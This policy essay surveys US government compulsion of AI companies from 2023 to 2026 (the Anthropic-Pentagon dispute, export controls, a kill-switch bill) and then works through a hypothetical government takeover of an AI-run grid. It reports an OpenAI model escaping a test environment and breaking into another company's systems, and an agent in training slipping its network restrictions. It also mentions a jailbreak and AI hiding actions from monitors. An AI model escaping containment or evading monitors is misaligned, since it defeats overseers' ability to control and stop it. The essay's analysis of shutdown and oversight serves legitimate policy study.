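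Neither Wingtech nor the court-appointed officials now control all of Nexperia. Wingtech still owns the company but cannot direct its head office, and by mid-November Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The officials run the European business and plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, as Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports. Wingtech claims the officials proposed splitting off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company.

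The Dutch government may still have achieved its main aim, since Nexperia's factories and much of its know-how remain in Europe. The Chinese plant also had a powerful government's support, which few foreign subsidiaries would have in an ordinary dispute. But Karremans issued his order to keep chips available to European industry, and it helped make them scarcer for several weeks.

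## Compulsion of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Congress has not passed a law for directing AI companies in an emergency. US officials have instead relied on laws meant for factories, exports and military purchasing. Between 2023 and 2026, they demanded information from AI developers, tried to change the terms on which the military could use one company's model, and forced the same company to withdraw two other models. They also reportedly considered using the Defense Production Act to influence who ran the chipmaker Nvidia.

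### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies. Developers of the largest models had to report their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The requirement initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, more than any public model was known to have used at the time.

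The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and in September of that year proposed a rule for quarterly reports. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The government received some information for about a year but did not establish a permanent reporting system. It had not asked any company to change a model or delay a release.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called even this duty "overreach". He thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. But a power to ask questions is much weaker than the power the Pentagon threatened to use in 2026.

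### The Pentagon's demand of February 2026

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target without a person deciding.

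That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in domestic surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts.

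Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats implied conflicting views of Anthropic, as a company too dangerous to use and as a supplier the government needed.

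### Priority access, contract terms and retraining

Rozenshtein argued the next day that the government's legal position depended on what it demanded. Title I of the Act, which contains the priority and allocation powers, clearly lets the government obtain an existing product ahead of other customers. It is less clear whether the government can dictate the terms of use or make a company change the product.

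Priority access is the easiest demand to defend. The government could require Anthropic to process the military's requests before those of other customers, a power it already uses regularly to buy software and IT services. But priority would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and objected to the conditions of that access.

Whether the government could remove the contract limits would have been a harder question. It could argue that Claude without the two restrictions was the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, sold on different terms. The Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary, which could include conditions that override a supplier's own.

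Anthropic could reply that its restrictions were part of the service and that it did not offer Claude to anyone without them. The Commerce Department's usual rules would support this, since they let a company refuse a priority order for a service it does not perform. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for products the companies do not normally make, but he thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it intended this. Rozenshtein agrees with another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, that neither side had "a slam dunk", but thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

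The government would have had the most trouble defending an order to retrain Claude. Developers build some limits into a model through training, and removing them means retraining the model, which looks much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. But the Supreme Court demanded clear statutory language in the tariff case, and that demand would weigh more heavily against an order the further it went beyond priority access.

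Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of these requests because Congress had chosen not to grant such authority. The Pentagon would have started from a stronger position because the Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, while the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. Anthropic could also have argued that its training choices were speech and that the First Amendment barred the government from making it express values it rejected, but courts have not settled whether that is right.

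The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, the version of Claude built for national security work, and had no technical means of enforcing the contract's two restrictions. An order removing those restrictions would have changed what the Pentagon was allowed to do without changing how Claude responded. For example, if the model's training led it to decline to choose targets for a drone, an officer could show it the new contract, but only further training could reliably change its answer.

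Rozenshtein expected that if Hegseth issued an order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a court to block it. He also thought a credible threat alone might be enough. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But on 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The government did not issue an order under the Act, so no court has ruled on any of these arguments.

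### The supply-chain designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He said he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make the company comply if it did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

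Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic could have hurt the company more than the loss of government sales. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, point out that Amazon and Google are major Pentagon contractors and supply the computing power Anthropic needs. The Justice Department later retreated in court, saying contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

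The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, which define the risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" an information technology product |
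| Notice to the company | Not required | Required, but can wait if the need is urgent |
| Court that ruled | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Endrias and Rozenshtein knew of only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. They acknowledged that a vendor able to restrict the military's use of a product during an operation creates a real reliability problem, but they thought the Pentagon could solve it by changing suppliers. They also doubted that Claude posed an urgent danger, since the military planned to keep using it for six months. According to a Wall Street Journal report they cite, American forces used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

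The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's public criticism and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. On 4 March, two days after the memorandum was dated, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

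### How the courts ruled

Anthropic challenged the designation in both courts on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

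In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism, had not given it a proper chance to respond, and had no evidence that it would sabotage its own model. She also treated Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against him, because an order under the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

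Lin relied partly on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a copy of Claude Gov once the Pentagon or its contractors have installed it. The copy does not change by itself, and to update it Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose reasoning people cannot fully inspect.

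Four weeks later, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the exclusion under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a security risk as the law defines it. The company builds restrictions into the model that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his answer to the argument that Anthropic meant no harm: the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

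Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas replied that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber".

The two courts disagreed less about the technology than their rulings suggest. Lin was mainly concerned with the copy the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not change, while Katsas was concerned with the copies the Pentagon would need later. If the Pentagon had kept its February 2026 version indefinitely, that version would have been safe from interference but would have fallen steadily behind newer models. Relying on Anthropic for updates would have given the company some influence over how the system behaved.

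Katsas identifies a real dependence, but his argument would apply to any company that trains an AI model for the military. The known refusals are also weak evidence that Anthropic would deliberately withhold a service in wartime. In the best-documented case from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which rejected some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon can also test each new version, which reduces the risk further, although tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions.

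Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not the open enforcement of contract terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Kevin Frazier likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

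Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over which lawful uses are allowed. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. The argument is strongest for systems soldiers would depend on in combat, where even a brief dispute over permission could be harmful. But it supports choosing another supplier better than it supports barring contractors from unrelated business with this one.

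The courts also disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views; his reasoning is reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay about such limits in January 2026, and acted only after the talks failed. This sequence is good evidence that advocacy alone did not cause the exclusion, but it does not explain why the president and Hegseth went so much further than ending a contract, which Lin found retaliatory.

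On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands, and Lin's ruling does not affect it.

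The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms and set out to remove it, though Hegseth had just praised it. The Pentagon did better with other suppliers. The day after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Endrias and Rozenshtein note that its published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use". Elsewhere in the government, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model by April, according to news reports cited by Lin.

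### The export-control order of June 2026

Anthropic released two more models in early June. It offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had vetted, because the model was good at finding security flaws in software. Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. The service switched to an older model if a user appeared to intend harm.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic shut off access the same day. Mike Masnick (2026) writes on the technology blog Techdirt that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, traces the order to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Masnick was unconvinced by the security explanation. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real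 Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), written after White House officials had explained the decision to the news site Axios, attributes it to an old grudge of Trump's. The timing fits the jailbreak explanation better, though both could have played a part.

Export controls normally restrict what companies can send abroad or share with foreign nationals, and are not designed to turn off a product for Americans. But a company with customers around the world cannot quickly check each one's nationality, so withdrawing the models from everyone was probably the safest way to comply. The control therefore had the effect of a shutdown order. It also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted organisations that could have used it to find and repair their security flaws.

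The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. The government had been able to stop two of the world's most advanced AI services within a day, without sending anyone to a data centre, because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed the order. Anthropic could not have carried out a similar order to turn off Claude Gov on the Pentagon's own systems, because it did not control access there.

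Anthropic may have strengthened its safeguards to get the models back. If so, it changed its behaviour under pressure, but the order itself restricted access to the models and set no requirements for how the company trained them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July. They wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted W. Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had been forced to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. They also cited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, which had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

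The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (draft of 13 July 2026) covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It applies only to a company that operates such a system or builds one into its own product, offers it to others through an online service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The bill would not cover an electricity company that used a model to run its own grid, but it could cover the model's provider.

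The revenue test could leave out the newest models. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after selling it for about a week at most, so the model had no revenue in 2025. The bill would have covered Anthropic only if the test counted revenue from earlier versions of Claude. The homeland security secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, which might close this gap before the next release but could also create new ones.

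Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop a model from running
- cut off all its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident". The term includes interference with a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count.

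The homeland security secretary would issue these requirements through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary would also have to consider a graduated system with milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving a customer to a backup or an earlier version. These measures could matter a great deal to a hospital or power company that cannot work without the model, but the bill does not require the final rules to include them.

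In an emergency, the secretary could order a company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The president would not need to declare an emergency, and no judge would have to approve the order first. The company would have to preserve the model weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The secretary would then have to check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means, and report to Congress.

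The secretary can use this power only after finding that an incident has occurred, so it might not have covered the jailbreak that led to the bill. A jailbreak shows that someone could misuse a model, but it may not yet have caused any harm or involved the model pursuing a goal of its own. The government could argue that a jailbroken model was defying its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", which the bill gives as an example of losing control. The company would answer that the model was doing what its user asked. The OpenAI incident fits the definition better, though lawyers could dispute whether a model that escapes from a test is still being tested.

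A company that received an order, such as one to shut down a model, would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for the order.

The bill would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test would owe that amount after 25 days. Both maximums are far above the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine, but the bill, unlike that Act, does not provide for prison. The secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing the penalties. Asking the attorney general to take the company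 to court would be faster.

Several groups that campaign for AI safety laws supported the bill, and its sponsors cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful models. The bill had not become law by early December. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

If Congress passed the bill, it would fill part of the gap that officials filled with export law in June. It would also require companies to prepare for a shutdown. The emergency section mentions stopping and restricting models but not retraining them. A secretary might argue that retraining was a "proportionate" response to an incident, but would then face the objections Rozenshtein raised to forced retraining under the Defense Production Act.

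### The report about Nvidia

In late November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act to help Jensen Huang return as chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run most leading AI models. The report, summarised in the Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, named Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg. A Pentagon official denied the report, saying that neither man had made such a proposal.

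The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's chief executive, but the Pentagon reportedly considered using it as leverage. A Trump administration official told the Post that the government could use the Act to make Nvidia switch production to less profitable military projects. The board might then have decided that rehiring Huang was cheaper. Britain's 2025 steel law, by contrast, lets a minister require a company to appoint particular directors.

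Huang got his job back, but there is little reason to credit the Act. The government issued no order, and the report does not establish that anyone delivered the threat to Nvidia's board. According to other reports, Vice President JD Vance spoke privately with Huang and helped assure the directors that the administration did not consider him a national security threat. Trump and Vance had reportedly come to believe that Huang was the only person protecting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If the board had feared losing the government's trust, the administration's assurance could have been enough for it to reinstate him.

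### Stopping a model and changing one

The government got its quickest result in June, when it wanted Anthropic to stop providing a service. The company already had the controls to do this, and anyone could check whether it had obeyed by trying to use the models, so officials did not need to understand how the models worked.

Changing how a model behaves would take much longer. A developer would have to work out which training produced the unwanted behaviour, retrain the model, and test whether the new version had lost other abilities. The government would have to repeat many of those tests or trust the developer's results. A developer that disliked the order could do the minimum, and officials might struggle to tell bad faith from a hard technical problem.

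No American official changed a model's behaviour by order in these years. But none is known to have formally ordered a company to retrain a model either, so it is unclear whether such an order would work. Hegseth asked for different terms of use, and when Anthropic refused, he turned to its competitors. He could do this because several companies could offer the military a similar product. A government dealing with the only provider able to run a particular system would have had to negotiate or test the limits of its powers.

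Even the success in June is weak evidence of what would happen if a company resisted. Anthropic contested the Pentagon's actions in court, but it had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and it shut down its models when the government restricted them. It also had a business to protect, and its customers, offices and executives were within reach of American courts.

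## What a government would need to run an AI-operated system

In June 2026, Anthropic was able to withdraw two models within a day because stopping an online service takes few people and little time. A government that took over an AI-run power grid would have to keep the electricity flowing, which is a much bigger job even if the grid operator, its AI provider and the AI itself all do what officials ask.

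### AI in control rooms today

Grid operators mostly use AI to advise human operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give operators recommendations so they can decide faster. *Control Room of the Future*, from the US national laboratory NREL, describes a "virtual operator assistant" that the laboratory is developing with a simulator of the western grid.

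AI already has a more direct role in some equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other American and allied agencies. This guidance notes that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads, while companies typically use large language models on their business networks. The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it.

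ERCOT's paper and the guidance both date from 2025, and companies may have gone further with AI since. Neither describes a grid on which AI makes most of the operating decisions, so the takeover below is hypothetical.

### An invented grid and its three companies

Suppose Ridgeway Grid balances supply and demand for eight million people in the United States. Its AI forecasts demand and sets the output of power stations and thousands of batteries, making about 12,000 adjustments an hour. Forty dispatchers on each shift watch the results and can override the AI. Another company, Calder, trained the AI and runs it on computers rented from a cloud company in another state. The companies and figures are invented.

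A war begins, and the president takes possession of Ridgeway for 90 days under a law that plainly allows it. The energy secretary appoints an administrator, who has run a power company but has never seen Ridgeway's control room.

### The first hour

The administrator serves the order on all three companies, because an order addressed to Ridgeway might not bind the other two. The first instruction should be to keep operating as before and to tell the administrator before changing anything. McAdoo did much the same with the railroads in 1917, when he left the companies' officers in their posts.

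Officials then post guards at the main control room and its backup, and let the dispatchers keep working. Next, they have to find out who can log in to which systems. In 1944, Army officers had to search Montgomery Ward's headquarters for the company's books. Ridgeway's staff would hand over a list of accounts, but it could be long and out of date.

Changing every password at once would be a mistake. The AI logs in to the grid's control system with its own digital key, as do many ordinary programs, and a technician who cancelled an unfamiliar key could accidentally cut the AI off from the power stations. CISA recommends that companies' logs distinguish the AI from other machines and users, which would make this less likely. It would be safer for the administrator to add accounts for two trusted engineers, leave current staff's accounts alone, and close former employees' accounts over the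 following days.

The administrator would also face a deadline in the first half-hour. According to PNNL, another US national laboratory, the organisations responsible for the high-voltage grid must assess its reliability every 30 minutes. They use software that tests, for example, whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a major line. Ridgeway's AI would make about 6,000 adjustments between assessments. The administrator could therefore use each assessment to check whether the grid is in a safe state, but not whether each adjustment was sensible.

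By the end of the hour, the administrator needs to know which company can change or stop the AI:

| Company | What it can change | How it can stop the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgeway | The limits on what the AI may do, and the data it receives | Disconnect it from the grid's control system |
| Calder | The model's version, instructions and settings | Stop the model from producing output |
| The cloud company | The number of computers available to Calder | Switch off the computers or suspend Calder's account |

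In an emergency, Ridgeway should normally be the one to disconnect the AI, because its dispatchers can prepare the grid first. The cloud company knows least about the consequences. A good contract would have settled much of this beforehand. CISA advises infrastructure companies to ask where a supplier hosts its models and whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. It also advises them to keep control over when to disable AI features.

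### How quickly a provider can stop a model

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) reports that the company can halt model output in a research job, such as a training run or a test, within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), OpenAI's Control Room system checks permissions whenever a job asks for more output from a model. The computers running the model check whether the job may continue and refuse the request if someone has halted the job. A halt can take up to 35 seconds to work because the computers temporarily store the results of earlier checks. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually wants to stop jobs instantly.

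The company had recently learned how slow a stop could be without such a system. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that on 20 September an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

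At Ridgeway's rate of 12,000 adjustments an hour, an AI would make about 117 more adjustments in 35 seconds and 30,000 in two and a half hours. A grid with some reserve could usually tolerate the shorter delay. But the 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem.

OpenAI's figure is also limited to its research and excludes the service it sells to customers. 凤凰网 reports that the customer service runs on a more centralised system with its own means of withdrawing a model. A grid operator would want to know how quickly a model can be withdrawn that way and would need to test the process regularly. Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order on 18 September telling state officials to promote a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

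If OpenAI's halt system breaks down or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse every request until the system is working again. This rule is sensible for research, where a false alarm only delays an experiment. On a grid, a fault in the halt system would shut off the AI even though nobody had ordered it. Ridgeway would need a halt system that also starts a replacement for the AI.

Stopping an AI is easier than using it to run a system, because stopping it is a single decision and officials can soon check that it worked. Running a power grid, for example, takes thousands of reasonable decisions an hour, and a poor one may go unnoticed for some time.

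However, Ridgeway's customers would still use electricity after the AI stopped. The power stations would hold their last settings, and their automatic controls would correct small imbalances for a while. If demand then rose by 500 megawatts over the next hour, someone would have to supply another 500 megawatts. The administrator can safely order a stop only if people or other software are ready to do that.

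### The first day

Officials should check early that their instructions are carried out. For example, the administrator could ask for a power station producing 200 megawatts to go down to 180 for ten minutes. Ridgeway's AI sends the instruction and logs that the station reduced its output. An engineer then reads the station's own meter, which the AI does not control. If the meter shows 180 megawatts, the administrator's instruction reached the turbine. One test cannot establish that the AI would follow a more complicated instruction, so officials would need to repeat the test with other stations and limits.

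Calder's service must also stay up, and a provider can disrupt its own service without meaning to. OpenAI has published accounts of several such failures:

| Date | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | A change that installed new monitoring software | All services badly degraded or unavailable for up to four hours and 22 minutes |
| 9 July 2025 | A faulty code change to an administrative system | One model degraded for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT search for about 35 |
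| 4 March 2026 | A scheduling system that carried out a large batch of delayed actions at once | Errors and delays across several models for about 30 minutes |

In the 2025 case, OpenAI ended the disruption quickly by reversing the change, because its engineers knew what they had just altered. Officials who had taken over the company that morning would have needed much longer to find the cause.

An administrator who wanted to check on Calder might order it to install new monitoring software on all its computers on the first day. OpenAI was doing roughly that when its services failed in 2024, so it would be safer to start with the records Calder already keeps and with Ridgeway's meters. The administrator could also ban non-essential changes for a few days. This would prevent some failures, but someone would still have to repair a broken cooling pump or replace a security certificate that was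 about to expire.

The government would have to keep paying for all this. Calder owes the cloud company money every month, and the cloud company might hesitate to extend it credit while Calder's main customer was under federal control. At Scunthorpe in 2025, the crews were willing to work, but the government still had to pay for raw materials. For Ridgeway, a written payment guarantee issued on the first day would probably be enough.

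The system may depend on very few people. Suppose nine of Calder's engineers understand the version of the model that Ridgeway uses, and twelve of Ridgeway's understand how it connects to the grid. The administrator needs their names, their phone numbers and a rota that gives them enough rest. Even willing engineers may want a promise that they will not be personally liable for following federal instructions. Some might also need a pay rise to turn down a competitor's offer.

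### Data centres, model weights and administrator accounts

A government that did not want to rely entirely on Calder could take possession of something that Calder uses. There are three obvious candidates:

| What the government holds | What it can do with it | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The data centre | Guard the computers, keep people out, or cut the power | Passwords, and control of copies running elsewhere |
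| The model weights | Run its own copy of one version on suitable computers | The surrounding software, later versions, and any power to stop Calder's copy |
| The administrator accounts | Start, stop, limit or replace the model from a distance | Staff who know the system, and protection against anyone with a more powerful account |

The data centre is the easiest part to seize because soldiers can locate it, although it is the least useful for running the system. Officials could stop the computers by switching off the power, but they could not operate them without the passwords. Switching off the power might also cut off a hospital or bank that rented computers in the same building.

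A large provider may not depend on any single building. In 2024 OpenAI operated hundreds of clusters (groups of linked computers) around the world. Experts cited by Stan point out that companies spread large models over many data centres so that one failure will not stop the service, and that a company may not control all of those centres. If Calder worked this way, its service might move to another site within minutes of the seizure. That would be good for the grid, but the government would be holding a building that no longer ran Ridgeway's AI.

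Weights are files, so the government could copy them while Calder kept using the original. With a copy, the government could continue to run the model if Calder went bankrupt or lost its data centres. It would still need enough specialised chips, the software that runs the model, and the programs that bring in Ridgeway's measurements and send out the model's instructions. Without those programs, the model could answer questions about electricity but could not monitor or adjust the grid.

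The government would also expose Calder to a risk of theft. The weights could be the most valuable thing the company owns, and someone could steal any new copy. The government could return a building in good order after 90 days, but even if it promised to delete the weights, Calder would find it hard to confirm that no copy remained.

Administrator accounts offer the most control for the least effort. An engineer who holds one can change the model's limits, restore an earlier version or stop the model without entering the data centre. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid shows how much someone can do with the right credentials. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the attackers stole login details from the electricity companies' office networks, used them to enter the control systems remotely, and opened the circuit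 breakers with the companies' own control software. Their malware helped them get in and slowed the repairs, but did not cause the blackout itself.

The attackers had probably spent six months or more learning how those networks worked. An official who had just been given a password would not have that knowledge. Someone with a higher-level account, perhaps at the cloud company, could also suddenly cancel the official's account. Australian officials, who can legally change a company's systems in a cyber incident, would face the same problems.

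For the first day, the administrator should therefore ask for accounts but leave the engineers to use them. For the longer term, the best safeguard would be a complete spare system. Calder could install a copy of the weights, software and data connections in a second data centre under government guard, and its own engineers could test the copy by running Ridgeway's AI there for an hour. That would take cooperation, money and probably several weeks.

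### Updates during the first month

A ban on changes becomes harder to maintain as the weeks pass. Ridgeway connects a new wind farm, a major line closes for repair, and the weather turns cold. CISA warns that AI models can become less accurate in conditions missing from their training data. Ridgeway depends on the developer for newer versions of its model, as the Pentagon does with Claude.

Calder would therefore need to keep supplying updates, and the administrator would need a way to accept them without simply trusting Calder. Ridgeway could first test each new version in a simulator, using records of a difficult day. The new version could then run alongside the old one for a week. Nobody would carry out its recommendations, but dispatchers would review where they differed from the old version's. If the new version later caused problems on the real grid, dispatchers could go back to the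 old one.

This would catch many faults but not all, since neither the records nor the trial week would contain every kind of emergency. It would also take time from the people who understood the system best, whom the government would also need to prepare for running the grid without AI.

### Can people still run the grid by hand?

The attackers struck all three Ukrainian companies within half an hour. They also wiped computers and permanently disabled devices that carried messages between the control rooms and the substations. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. The companies still restored power to the roughly 225,000 affected customers within several hours by working manually.

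They took longer to return to normal. More than two months later, they were still running "under constrained operations", NDTV reported in 2016. People had restored power by hand, but manual operation did not fully replace the automation.

The case is only partly encouraging for Ridgeway. The attack hit local distribution companies, and SANS and E-ISAC rate its effect on Ukraine's whole power system as low. A circuit breaker can stay closed once a worker has closed it, but operators must balance a region's supply and demand continuously because customers keep changing how much electricity they use. The Ukrainian companies also had crews who knew how to work without the control system.

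Ridgeway's dispatchers might have lost that ability. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The warning is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much skill grid operators have lost.

### What 40 dispatchers could do

If Ridgeway's dispatchers are still skilled and each can make 30 adjustments an hour, 40 of them can make 1,200. The AI makes 12,000 an hour, so the 40 dispatchers could cover 10 percent of its work. Ridgeway would need 400 dispatchers on duty at once to make every adjustment by hand.

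The government can improve the ratio by adding people or by giving them less to do. Suppose 9,000 of the hourly adjustments are small changes to batteries. Engineers could set the batteries to follow a simple fixed rule instead, leaving 3,000 adjustments. Ridgeway could remove perhaps another 600 by holding its large power stations at a steady output for longer and keeping more of them in reserve.

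| How Ridgeway runs the grid | Adjustments needed per hour | Covered by 40 dispatchers | Covered by 80 dispatchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the AI runs it | 12,000 | 10% | 20% |
| With the batteries on a fixed rule | 3,000 | 40% | 80% |
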